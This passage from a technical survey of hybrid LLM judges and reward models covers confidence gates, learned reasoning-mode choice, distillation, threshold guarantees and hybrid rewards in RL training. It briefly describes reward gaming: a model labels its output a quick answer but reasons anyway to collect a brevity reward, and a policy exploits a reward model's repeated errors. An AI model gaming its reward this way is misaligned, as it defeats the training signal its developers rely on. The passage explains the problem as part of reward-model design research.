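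Blending doesn't always give the most accurate verdict. On DecisionPivot, the 9-billion-parameter model judged 56.6% of pairs correctly with equal weights, 59.9% with the 0.75 weight and 61.5% with the reasoned probabilities alone. Zhuang and colleagues chose 0.75 to improve the probabilities, which they measured on held-out data with the Brier score (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome). On that data, the reasoned probabilities were somewhat overconfident. For the largest model, moving from equal weights to 0.75 cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.7 to 1.6 points. On another set of benchmarks, the same change widened the gap by 0.8 to 2.0 points, so a developer should choose the weight using data that resembles the intended use.

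The training also rewards better probabilities, whereas CAMEL and F/S-RM reward correct verdicts:

Reward = score of reasoned probabilities − score of quick probabilities − 0.0001 × tokens beyond 3,072

The scores are highest on average when the probabilities match how often each option is right. A frozen copy of the model supplies both sets of probabilities, so the model being trained can increase its reward only by writing more useful or shorter reasoning. For the 9-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of reasoning that finished within the token limit from 46% to 94%. It also cut the reasoning's average length from 2,494 to 868 tokens, while accuracy on held-out decisions hardly changed.

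Blending the quick and reasoned judgments is useful when a system needs the probability itself, for example to decide whether a person should review the case. But selecting the highest-scoring of many answers can make the confidence in that answer too high, even if the probabilities were well calibrated before selection. If only the verdict matters, replacing the quick verdict with the reasoned one is simpler and, on DecisionPivot, slightly more accurate.

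### Training the model to choose when to reason

A confidence gate makes the model reason whenever it is unsure, even when reasoning won't help, as with F/S-RM on JudgeBench's knowledge questions. Training can instead reward the model for choosing to reason when reasoning improves its answers. The model states its choice in its first token, and the rest of its output follows that choice. The two recent systems described next apply this approach to general reasoning models, and neither has been tested as a reward model.

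Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, train a model to begin with either a token for reasoning or a token for a quick answer. Earlier methods rewarded short outputs as a whole, which also discouraged long reasoning that led to correct answers. ADaPT applies the efficiency reward only to the first token, and the later tokens are rewarded only for a correct answer. During training, half the attempts at each question must start in each mode, which gives an estimate of quick accuracy, Q, and reasoned accuracy, R. The extra reward for choosing to reason is

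Mode reward = −[α(Q − γ) + (1 − α)(Q − R)]

The first part favors reasoning when the accuracy of quick answers falls below a required level γ, and the second favors it when reasoning is more accurate. α sets the balance between them. With α at 0.5 and γ at 0.8, choosing to reason earns 0.35 if quick answers are right 50% of the time and reasoned ones 90%. It loses 0.10 if both are always right. But if both are right only 30% of the time, it earns 0.25 even though reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. A developer who wants to avoid useless reasoning should therefore keep α low.

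| ADaPT, 7 billion parameters | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers quickly | 57.9% | 423 |
| Chooses its mode | 62.7% | 1,031 |
| Always reasons | 63.7% | 1,569 |

Choosing the mode at random, with the same average number of tokens, would give about 61.0%. The learned choice beats random choice by 1.7 points overall and by about 4 points on MATH-500, but does slightly worse on a set of Olympiad problems. A developer can also raise or lower the probability of the reasoning token after training, which works like moving a threshold.

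*Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) trains a small model to choose among three modes: NoThink, Short and Long. A correct answer earns a reward of up to 1.3 in NoThink and 1.2 in Short, but these rewards shrink as the output grows. A correct answer in Long always earns 1.0. NoThink therefore gives the highest reward for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, Short up to about 3,000 and Long beyond that. On MATH-500, the trained model used 41% fewer tokens than the original, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. It used 76% fewer tokens on the easier GSM8K problems and 12% fewer on the much harder AIME problems.

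The main danger is that the model settles on one mode. Any mode with a small lead gets chosen more often, so training reinforces it further and the others disappear. Kassenaar and colleagues counter this by forcing the model to use each mode early in training and adjusting the advantages to favor modes it rarely uses. An earlier two-mode version failed on Countdown, a number puzzle. Longer reasoning solved almost no additional problems, so the model had nothing to learn from and settled on a single mode within 50 training steps. A judge would face the same problem if reasoning made no difference on any of its training comparisons.

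A model can also label its response a quick answer and then reason anyway, while still receiving the reward for brevity. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) explains why a single token limit only partly prevents this. A low limit rejects quick answers to complex questions even when they contain no extra reasoning, and a high limit leaves room for reasoning in answers to simple questions. Kassenaar and colleagues used limits of 1,024 tokens for NoThink and 3,000 for Short. A pairwise judge avoids the problem because its quick verdict is a single token, and the system can stop generation there.

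*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate router, RACER, to decide which comparisons need a reasoning judge. The aim is to maximize accuracy within a fixed average cost. To prepare for comparisons that differ from its training data, RACER plans for a harder and costlier mix than it has seen. It gives extra weight to comparisons the judge gets wrong when estimating accuracy, and to expensive comparisons when estimating cost. The paper reports that RACER balances accuracy and cost better than other routers when the data changes.

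Training a model to choose when to reason is worth the extra effort if reasoning helps on some comparisons but not on others that look equally uncertain. For a judge like F/S-RM, the word "tie" could serve as the reasoning token, and the probability of the correct first token would give Q without sampling. This hasn't been tested on a reward model, so a gate on the margin is the safer starting point.

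### Writing a critique before every score

CLoud and Critic-RM, both from 2024, are early hybrids without a gate. The model writes a critique of a single answer, and an added output layer then computes a score from the answer and the critique. Every answer gets a numerical reward and an explanation that a developer can read, but the model has to write a critique every time.

The critique helps only if it is good and the score depends on it. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs that use the same 3-billion-parameter model and are trained on preferences labeled by a larger teacher model. In one, CLoud, the small model writes its own critiques. In another, SynRM, the teacher writes them, both in training and when the system judges new answers.

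| Design | Who writes the critique | RewardBench, GPT-4o as teacher | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scalar model | No one | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| CLoud | The small model | 64.2% | 68.1% |
| SynRM | The teacher | 75.4% | 78.0% |

The small model did worse with its own critiques than with none. The teacher's critiques helped, but SynRM then needs the larger model for every score, and Qwen3-14B scores 83.9% on RewardBench judging alone. Xue and colleagues report the opposite order for the two critique designs, with 82.8% for CLoud and 70.4% for SynRM, so the ranking probably depends on the base model and training data. An earlier test by Liu and colleagues also suggested that critiques and scores are only weakly linked.

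A later design drops the added output layer. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses this design for the critic, the network that estimates a policy's typical reward. The critic writes out its reasoning, then rates the likelihood of success with a whole number from 0 to 10. Unlike a reward model, a critic needs information about how capable the policy is, and even GPT-5 made poor estimates without it.

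Critique-then-score models make sense when every answer needs both a score and an explanation and the model is large enough to write accurate critiques. A developer who needs only the score should first check that replacing the critique with a wrong one changes the score.

### Training a scalar model on a judge's verdicts

A slow judge takes the least compute when it runs only while preparing training data. In this process, called distillation, the judge labels a set of comparisons and a scalar model learns to predict its labels. The scalar model then produces each score in one pass. Labeling 10,000 comparisons at 1,000 tokens each takes 10 million tokens, while judging every pair of answers in the training run described earlier takes 560 million. Skywork-Reward-V2 used some labels from reasoning models in this way.

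Zhou and colleagues measured how much of a judge's accuracy a scalar model can retain. Their teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the scalar model, or student, was based on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They started from 10,000 prompts with no human labels. The first student learned only which answer the teacher preferred. The second used their full method, RM-Distiller, which adds three things:

- **Edited answers.** The teacher corrects a rejected answer while changing as little as possible. If the answer says that `L[0]` gives the last element of a Python list, the correction changes only the index, to `L[-1]`. The student then can't tell the two apart by length or style.
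- **Strength of preference.** The teacher scores both answers, and the student learns to match the difference. If the teacher's scores differ by 3 and the student's by 1.5, the loss is (1.5 − 3)², or 2.25.
- **Practice in writing.** The student also learns to predict the teacher's own answers, so that it doesn't lose its knowledge of language while learning to score.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench: easy | RM-Bench: normal | RM-Bench: hard | RM-Bench: average |
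|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 14B | 83.9% | 83.6% | 71.7% | 52.1% | 69.1% |
| Student, preferences only | 71.8% | 89.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% | 56.7% |
| Student, full method | 80.2% | 87.2% | 66.3% | 34.6% | 62.7% |

The fairest measure is the share of the teacher's advantage over random guessing that the student keeps. With preferences alone, the student kept 64% on RewardBench and 35% on RM-Bench, compared with 89% and 66% with the full method. The edited answers and preference strengths account for most of the improvement. The full method also needs less data, scoring 76.4% on RewardBench with 1,000 prompts, compared with 64.6% for preferences alone.

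The students fall furthest behind the teacher when style is misleading. On RM-Bench's hard level, the teacher is right on about half of the comparisons and the better student on only 35%. Both students beat the teacher on the easy level, where the right answer is the more elaborate one. They seem to have learned a stronger preference for elaborate answers than the teacher has, and this preference largely doesn't show up in RewardBench scores.

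Zhou and colleagues turned off the teacher's reasoning mode, so this experiment probably doesn't show how much of the benefit of long reasoning carries over to the student. A reasoning teacher would give better labels in mathematics and code, but the student would still have to reach those verdicts in one pass. The Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trails F/S-RM by about ten points on JudgeBench's puzzles, which suggests that labels can't fully replace reasoning there.

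Distillation can work better on a narrow task. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines the scores of many imperfect judges into one estimate of whether an answer is correct, then trains a model with about 400 million parameters to predict that estimate. On GPQA's science questions, the small model kept almost all of the combined judges' performance with 99.97% fewer operations than the 70-billion-parameter judges. However, it was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the remaining 20%, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on other subjects.

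*VeriFine* (2026) uses distillation to train models that reason about driving. A large vision-language model grades each output on several criteria, but it is too slow and expensive to call throughout reinforcement learning. A small student model therefore predicts all the grades in one pass, about 300 times faster. Because the grades are separate, a developer can see which criterion lowered a score.

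Distillation is the best choice when a system has to score very large numbers of similar answers and can't wait for reasoning. If the answers vary widely, the distilled model could instead score them first, with a router sending uncertain cases to the original judge. The router would still need a way to catch elaborate wrong answers, since the distilled model may score them with confidence.

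## Setting the threshold and finding the errors it lets through

Every gate lets some wrong verdicts stand, because a model can be confident and wrong. The threshold determines how many of these errors remain and how much reasoning the developer pays for. Wu and colleagues based F/S-RM's thresholds on its average confidence in training. That takes little work, but a model may be more confident on comparisons it has trained on, and the average gives no indication of the accuracy or cost that will result. A developer with several hundred labeled comparisons can choose more carefully:

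1. Collect labeled comparisons that resemble the intended use and were not in the training data. Split them by prompt into two halves, one for choosing the threshold and one for the final figures.
2. Get both verdicts on every comparison, including the ones the gate would settle quickly. Record each verdict, the quick verdict's confidence and the number of tokens written.
3. Sort the comparisons by confidence and move the threshold through the whole range. The records give the accuracy and cost of each setting without running the model again.
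4. Plot accuracy against cost, along with two baselines. One reasons about a random share of the comparisons, and the other picks the right verdict whenever either verdict is right.
5. Choose a threshold on the first half, then report accuracy, exit rate and cost for each domain on the second.

The second step takes a lot of compute, but without it a developer can't tell which confident errors reasoning would have corrected. Separate figures for each domain matter because an average can hide a larger loss in one of them. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter F/S-RM scores 0.3 points lower overall with its gate than when it always reasons, but it loses 1.3 points in code. It loses nothing in safety, although the gate settles 60% of those comparisons without reasoning.

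At the same threshold, reasoning can also improve accuracy by very different amounts on different data. Zhuang and colleagues tested their 9-billion-parameter model at a threshold of 0.9. On held-out data similar to its training data, reasoning added 1.0 point of accuracy, using an average of 596 tokens. On DecisionPivot, it raised the share of pairs judged correctly from 22.3% to 59.9%, using 1,365 tokens.

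### Accuracy and cost at a given exit rate

If e is the exit rate, q is the accuracy of the quick verdicts that stand and r is the accuracy of the reasoned verdicts on the other comparisons, then

Accuracy with the gate = e · q + (1 − e) · r

On RM-Bench, F/S-RM's gate let 2,860 of 7,962 quick verdicts stand, an exit rate of 35.9%. (Another table in the paper gives 35.4%.) Of these verdicts, 142 were wrong, so q is 95.0%. The reported accuracy of 87.9% then implies that r is 83.9%:

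0.359 × 95.0% + 0.641 × 83.9% = 87.9%

Both q and r depend on the threshold, because the gate accepts quick verdicts on the easier comparisons and sends the harder ones to reasoning. Using the model's overall accuracies instead, 80.3% for quick verdicts and 88.2% for reasoned ones, would give 85.4%, the expected accuracy of a random gate with the same exit rate.

Only the exits can make the gated system differ from one that always reasons:

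Change in accuracy = (exits where only the quick verdict is right − exits where only the reasoned verdict would be right) / all comparisons

Reasoning would have fixed 46 of the 142 errors and repeated the other 96. But the gate lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points, or 27 judgments, so the quick verdict must have been right on about 19 exits where reasoning would have been wrong.

For cost, the quick verdict's single token is negligible, so

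Share of tokens saved ≈ e × (average reasoning length the exits would have needed / average reasoning length over all comparisons)

On RM-Bench, the gate's 22.3% saving implies that, on the comparisons where the model skipped reasoning, its reasoning would have been only 62% of the average length, or about half as long as what it wrote for the other comparisons. Easy comparisons tend to have short reasoning, so skipping it saves less than the number of easy comparisons suggests.

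| Benchmark | Exits | Wrong exits | Errors reasoning would have fixed | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,768 of 5,970 (46.4%) | 68 | 18 | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 2,860 of 7,962 (35.9%) | 142 | 46 | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 59 of 700 (8.4%) | 4 | 0 | 6.2% |

Savings shrink on hard tests mainly because fewer quick verdicts reach the thresholds, which stay the same on every benchmark. F/S-RM's 39% saving on RewardBench could almost disappear on difficult questions.

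### Comparing the gate with its baselines

The next table gives two versions of random routing, calculated from F/S-RM's overall accuracies. The first has the same exit rate as the gate. The second generates the same number of tokens as the gate, so it is the fairer comparison.

| Benchmark | Random, same exit rate | Random, same tokens | F/S-RM's gate | Right whenever either verdict is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
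| RewardBench | 89.9% | 90.2% | 92.0% | 98.9% |
| RM-Bench | 85.4% | 86.5% | 87.9% | 92.2% |
| JudgeBench | 71.8% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 90.3% |

With the same number of tokens, the gate beats random routing by 1.8 points on RewardBench, 1.4 on RM-Bench and 1.0 on JudgeBench. The JudgeBench gain amounts to only seven judgments. The last column is an upper limit that includes some lucky guesses.

Two of those upper limits may also be too high, because the paper's tables give different counts of the quick errors that reasoning could fix. Wu and colleagues report that the gate sent 1,459 of 1,523 fixable errors (95.8%) to reasoning, but their breakdown of which verdicts were right on each benchmark gives 1,803 fixable errors. Both counts are 952 for RM-Bench, but they differ for RewardBench (436 versus 671) and JudgeBench (135 versus 180).

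The gate's capture rate was 80.9% if it caught 1,459 of 1,803 errors, or 96.5% if it missed only 64. The most trustworthy figure comes from RM-Bench, where the gate caught 906 of the 952 fixable errors, or 95.2%. Random routing would have caught about 64% of them.

The smaller count seems more plausible for RewardBench. The larger one would mean that reasoning corrected at least 97% of the quick errors the gate sent to it, compared with 63% on RM-Bench. With the smaller counts, the upper limits would fall to about 94.8% on RewardBench and 84.4% on JudgeBench, so a better gate could improve accuracy by less than Wu and colleagues suggest.

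A capture rate also means little without the exit rate. On JudgeBench, the gate caught every fixable error in the smaller count, but it sent 92% of the comparisons to reasoning.

### How much is an error worth?

The choice of threshold depends partly on whether accuracy or saving tokens matters more. F/S-RM's simpler gate, which uses one measure of confidence, averages 84.1% accuracy and saves 41.0% of tokens, while the combined gate averages 84.3% and saves 22.5%.

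If reasoning takes 1,000 tokens on average, switching from the combined gate to the simpler one saves about 185 tokens per comparison and adds one error in every 410 comparisons. That is roughly 75,000 tokens saved per extra error, or 30 cents at the $4 per million tokens assumed earlier. The combined gate is the better choice if an error costs the developer more than that.

The money saved per extra error differs between tasks. On RM-Bench, the simpler gate adds one error in every 145 comparisons and saves 142 tokens per comparison, or only about 8 cents per extra error. It scores 1.0 point lower than always reasoning on RM-Bench and 1.0 point higher on JudgeBench, so the differences cancel out in the average.

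Wu and colleagues also tried thresholds at the minimum, 25th percentile, average and 75th percentile of confidence on correctly judged training comparisons. The gate saved many tokens with little change in accuracy when the threshold was between the 25th percentile and the average, so those two settings are a reasonable place to start a search.

### Evidence against routing by margin

A small margin doesn't always identify the cases where a better judge would help most. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using GPT-5 as a pointwise judge. GPT-5 gave each of four answers to a prompt a score from 0 to 100, and the system kept the highest-scoring answer. A gate could send some prompts to a perfect judge, simulated with the dataset's reference scores, which lie between 0 and 1.

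On 500 prompts, with a quarter sent to the perfect judge, the average quality of the chosen answers was 0.798 when the gate picked prompts at random and 0.836 when it picked the best possible prompts to send. Sending the prompts with the smallest gap between the top two scores gave 0.800, or 5% of the possible gain over random selection. Landesberg then had GPT-5 state a 95% confidence interval with each score. Sending the prompts with the widest intervals gave 0.808, or 26% of that gain.

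The margin failed mainly because it hardly varied. GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores, and on 99% of prompts at least two answers tied for the highest. The margin was therefore almost always zero, so a gate couldn't use it to rank prompts.

Landesberg also gives a second explanation, based on the size of the mistakes:

Expected gain from a better judge = probability that the first judge is wrong × average loss when it is wrong

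GPT-5 was right slightly more often when its margin was large, but its mistakes in those cases tended to be worse. The two effects roughly canceled out, leaving a correlation of −0.03 between margin and gain. This explanation has less support than the first, because 99% of the 5,000 prompts in the main dataset were ties, leaving only about 50 with any margin.

Landesberg's results are a warning for best-of-N selection, where the harm from an error depends on how much worse the chosen answer is. They don't show that CAMEL's gate fails on its own benchmarks, because the setting is different. CAMEL and F/S-RM compare two answers directly, and their margins come from token probabilities, which vary continuously and rarely tie. Pairwise benchmarks also count every error equally, so the gain from reasoning depends only on how often it corrects the verdict.

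Stated intervals worked even though they were too narrow, covering the reference score only 74% of the time. Scores with wider intervals were wrong more often and by more. Writing the interval increased GPT-5's output from 6 tokens to 21. When Landesberg instead told it to think step by step, it wrote 287 tokens and its accuracy fell from 39% to 35%. The spread across five scores of each answer predicted the gain as well as the intervals did. Scoring five times also cut ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but it took five times as many calls.

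However, asking a judge for its confidence doesn't always work. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) and *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) had pairwise judges state their confidence as a number, then measured how often a right verdict received higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence scored 55% on a set of chat comparisons, and its token probabilities scored 64%. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on RewardBench, the figures were 50% and 73%. A developer should therefore test several measures on the same labeled data and keep the one that best predicts where reasoning helps.

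### Confidence after choosing the best answer

Even a well-calibrated judge can become overconfident when a system uses its scores to choose among answers. Zhuang and colleagues used their 9-billion-parameter model to estimate the probability that an answer was correct. When it gave a single answer a probability between 80% and 90%, the answer was correct 92% of the time. When it scored 32 answers and the highest score fell in the same range, that answer was correct only 78% of the time.

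Part of the reason is that choosing the highest score favors answers the judge happened to overrate. The other answers' scores also indicate how hard the problem is. On an easy problem, at least one of 32 answers would probably score above 90%, so a winning score of 85% suggests a hard problem. Among answers scored between 80 and 90%, accuracy was 98.3% when the other answers' average score was high, 93.4% when it was middling and 75.6% when it was low.

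With 16 answers to choose from, judges were overconfident about the selected answer in 111 of 113 pairings of answering model and judge. This overconfidence grew with the number of answers in all 126 runs.

Gates cause a similar distortion. For 11 of 12 models, reasoned verdicts were less accurate on the cases a gate had sent to reasoning than on the remaining cases, even when the verdicts were equally confident. If reasoned verdicts are calibrated on all comparisons and a gate is added afterwards, their confidence can therefore overstate their accuracy on the cases the gate sends to reasoning.

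Zhuang and colleagues calibrate the confidence on the output of the whole system. They run labeled examples through the same selection process and fit a model that uses the winning score, the average score and the number of answers to predict whether the chosen answer is correct. For gates, they group the examples by the confidence of the quick verdict and fit a separate correction for each group.

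Before the correction, the difference between average confidence and accuracy ranged from −11.7 to +20.5 points across 184 settings. The correction narrowed that range to between −2.7 and +2.1. On new datasets, the corrected confidence was still up to 6.1 points too high. The correction changes only the reported confidence, so the system still chooses the same answer.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

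A threshold that gives a 5% error rate on a few hundred labeled comparisons may give a higher one on new comparisons. Jung and colleagues allow for this uncertainty when they choose a threshold. The user sets the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. Jung and colleagues use a δ of 10% and usually 500 labeled comparisons.

The method begins with a very strict threshold and counts the verdicts it accepts and the errors among them. It then computes an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate at which the probability of seeing so few errors is still δ. If 100 accepted verdicts include five errors, the bound is 9.1%. If the bound is at most α, the method tries a slightly looser threshold. It continues until a threshold fails, then uses the last one that passed.

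Showing that an error rate is low takes a lot of labeled data. Even with no errors, a threshold must accept 45 labeled comparisons before the upper bound on the error rate falls to 5%, and 230 before it falls to 1%.

Jung and colleagues apply this method to a series of judges: Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a judge's confidence is below its threshold, it passes the comparison to the next judge, and the system gives no verdict if all three are unsure. The tests used 1,000 random splits of a set of real chat comparisons, and the target was 85% agreement with people.

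| Method | Comparisons given a verdict | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, accepting stated probabilities as accurate | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold that just meets the target on the labeled data | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges, threshold with a guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Setting the threshold to just meet the target on labeled data worked only about half the time, as expected when the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The guaranteed version met the target in 91% of splits, in line with the 90% that Jung and colleagues had specified. To measure confidence, each judge answered five times with different example preferences in its prompt, and the total cost was 2.8 times that of asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one call per judge, the cost fell to 66% of GPT-4's, but the share of comparisons with a verdict dropped to 60.9%.

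Badshah and colleagues offer a less strict guarantee. They measure uncertainty from a judge's average probabilities over both answer orders, then pick the loosest threshold that satisfies

errors among accepted verdicts + 1 ≤ α × number of accepted verdicts

With 100 accepted verdicts and an α of 10%, Badshah and colleagues' method allows nine errors, while Jung and colleagues' method allows five. Badshah and colleagues' method allows more because it guarantees an error rate below α only on average over many possible sets of labeled data, so the threshold from any one set can give an error rate above α. In their tests with a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

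With an α of 5%, F/S-RM's results on RM-Bench satisfy Badshah and colleagues' rule but not Jung and colleagues'. Of its 2,860 exits, 142 were errors, or just under 5%. Jung and colleagues' bound would be about 5.5%, so their method would require a stricter threshold. Both calculations treat the judgments as independent, but RM-Bench takes several from each prompt, so the real uncertainty is larger.

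In a hybrid, these guarantees cover only the verdicts used to set the threshold. If a developer certifies only the quick verdicts, the reasoned ones can have any error rate. Certifying the system as a whole can hide a high error rate in one kind of verdict. Zhuang and colleagues set a 5% target error rate for a 4-billion-parameter model that used reasoning on about a tenth of its cases. With ordinary thresholds, 27.9% of its accepted reasoned verdicts were wrong. When they certified quick and reasoned verdicts separately, the system accepted no reasoned verdicts, and its error rate was 4.6%.

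Choosing the best of several answers can also break a threshold's error guarantee. When thresholds were certified on single answers for a 5% error rate, the system exceeded that rate in 44 of 67 combinations of answering model and judge once it chose the best of 16 answers. It exceeded the rate in none when the thresholds were certified on the chosen answers.

The labeled data must also resemble the comparisons the system will judge. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of mismatch by setting thresholds on answers from some language models and judging answers from others. The system still met its target more than 90% of the time, though it gave slightly fewer verdicts.

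Later papers question another assumption, that higher confidence always means fewer errors. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, find that the assumption can fail even for GPT-4. They train a small network to rank verdicts that people agree with above those they don't. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, find that the problem grows with the number of answers the judge chooses among. They compared pairs of thresholds and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement with people. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge choosing among summaries, this happened in 14% of pairs with five answers and 34% with twenty. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence carried no information.

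The guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption if the developer fixes the list of thresholds in advance, though both papers treat it as if it does. The search can end on a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α only if it passes the strictest such threshold, which happens with probability at most δ. When confidence predicts correctness poorly, the search tends to stop early, so the system accepts fewer verdicts than it could.

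Li and colleagues split the choice among many answers into two steps. The judge first makes a shortlist long enough to have a chosen probability, such as 95%, of including the answer people prefer. It then picks one answer from the shortlist only if that answer leads the others by a large enough margin. If the second step is also right 95% of the time, the combined guarantee is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. This guarantee needs the extra assumption that the shortlist is no more likely to miss the preferred answer when the final margin is large.

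When no judge can settle a comparison confidently, the system needs an alternative to lowering the threshold. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) lets a system return a set of possible verdicts instead of a single one. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web for evidence and gives no verdict if it is still unsure. Searching may suit factual comparisons, where reasoning adds little.

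## Using hybrid verdicts as rewards in training

A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. The policy learns from the size of each reward as well as its sign, its answers change as it learns, and it can exploit any mistake the reward model makes repeatedly. Few researchers have trained a policy on a hybrid's verdicts, so much of the evidence comes from policies trained with only a quick judge or only a reasoning judge.

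### Turning verdicts into rewards

RLOO and GRPO need a number for every answer, but DeepSeek-R1, the judge in Xu and colleagues' router, returns only a win, a loss or a tie. The router's advantage for the first of four answers is the average of three estimated reward differences:

Advantage of A = (d(A, B) + d(A, C) + d(A, D)) / 3

If the small model's quick verdict is kept, d is that model's output, p. If the comparison goes to DeepSeek-R1, d is 2 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry model these values are log-odds, so 2 means an 88% probability that the answer is better.

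Suppose the small model's outputs match scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for answers A, B, C and D, and the router sends only the comparison of A with B to the judge.

| Advantage | Small model alone | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Judge prefers B, with a win worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.13 | −0.47 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| C | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
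| D | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The problem is clearest in the second column, where B drops from second place to last even though the judge agrees with the small model that A is better than B, and no verdict put B below C or D. B's advantage fell because its loss to A now counts for 2 instead of 0.2, which outweighs its two small wins over C and D. If the small model's differences are typically 5 or 6, the opposite happens, and the judge's corrections hardly matter.

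One remedy is to set the value of a win to log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the judge's measured accuracy on the comparisons it receives. A win from a judge that is right 75% of the time would then be worth 1.1 instead of 2. This puts the two models on the same scale only if the small model is calibrated too. It also treats confidence as a measure of how much better one answer is, although a judge can assign high confidence to a very slight difference.

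Ma and colleagues trained a customer-service agent with a reward that blends the two models' scores. They chose the thresholds and weights on held-out data so that the combined scores would match a panel of larger judges' ranking of replies as closely as possible. After this training, their 4-billion-parameter agent scored 0.441 on agreement with expert replies, compared with 0.337 after supervised training alone. Engineers adopted 46.6% of its replies in production, the highest rate in the study. The researchers also accepted several reference replies per question during training, so the hybrid reward accounts for only part of the gain.

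### The policies trained with the router

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with RLOO for one pass over 19,456 prompts, with four answers to each. Four answers form six pairs per prompt, for a total of 116,736 comparisons.

| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
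| Most uncertain 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| Most uncertain 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| Random 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| Random 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

The first two benchmarks measure how often a language-model judge prefers the policy's answer to one from a version of GPT-4, and MT-Bench uses ratings from 1 to 10. On Arena-Hard, the small model alone provides 3.6 of the 5.3 points gained at the largest budget, and the router adds 1.7. Choosing comparisons by uncertainty beats choosing them at random at every budget on the first two benchmarks, but the Arena-Hard margins are 1.2 to 2.4 points, and each score has a confidence interval of about two points either way. On MT-Bench, random choice at the smallest budget ties with uncertainty-based choice at the largest.

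With random routing, the policy did worse on Arena-Hard at the two smaller budgets than with no judge. This could be chance, but a mismatch of scale would have the same effect, because random routing replaces many correct verdicts with a fixed value of 2 or −2.

Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy on DeepSeek-R1's verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much of the judge's benefit the router captures, or whether training only on the judge's verdicts would produce a better policy.

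### Rewards based on wins

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to count wins. *RRC* (ranking-based reward construction; Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses rankings to build rewards from a judge that always reasons. The usual method compares each answer with one reference answer and uses the judge's probability for the verdict token as the reward. But after written reasoning, that probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1. In a check of a judge that rates single answers, only 11.7% of its probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9, so most of the probabilities couldn't separate two good answers.

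RRC has two versions. In the first, the judge compares every pair of answers in a group, and each answer earns 0.1 for each win. If the verdicts form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), an algorithm looks for a ranking that contradicts as few of them as possible. In the second, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of "anchor" answers, generated in advance by a reference policy, and the reward is based on how many anchors it beats. Either version can repeat each comparison eight times and take a majority vote.

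The next table shows results for 8-billion-parameter reward models and groups of eight answers. The number of judgments follows from the design, which uses eight anchors per prompt.

| Source of the reward | Judgments per prompt | Training time | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 | 8.2 hours | 33.2% |
| Judge's probability | 8 | 10.5 hours | 35.8% |
| Wins within the group | 28 | 13.2 hours | 38.7% |
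| Wins within the group, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 hours | 40.0% |
| Wins against anchors | 64 | 10.6 hours | 39.4% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 hours | 41.3% |

Switching to the generative judge and counting wins within the group added 5.5 points over the scalar model and took 61% longer. Counting wins accounted for 2.9 of those points. The rest came from switching to the generative judge, which had also been trained on human-written explanations that the scalar model was not trained on.

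The amount of judging does not easily explain the training times. Wang and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient option, but using eight anchors requires more than twice as many comparisons as the first version. Adding voting raises this to 18 times as many, yet training still took less time than with the first version. The judge ran on eight GPUs while the policy trained, so much of its work may not have added to the training time. With fewer GPUs, the number of comparisons should affect training time more.

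RRC's gain doesn't come only from using more judgments. In a test with 3-billion-parameter judges, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judgments as RRC. The probability method reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while RRC, which counts wins within the group, reached 36.4%. Comparing an answer with several others seems to provide more information than comparing it repeatedly with the same reference. In mathematics, RRC led by only 0.4 points.

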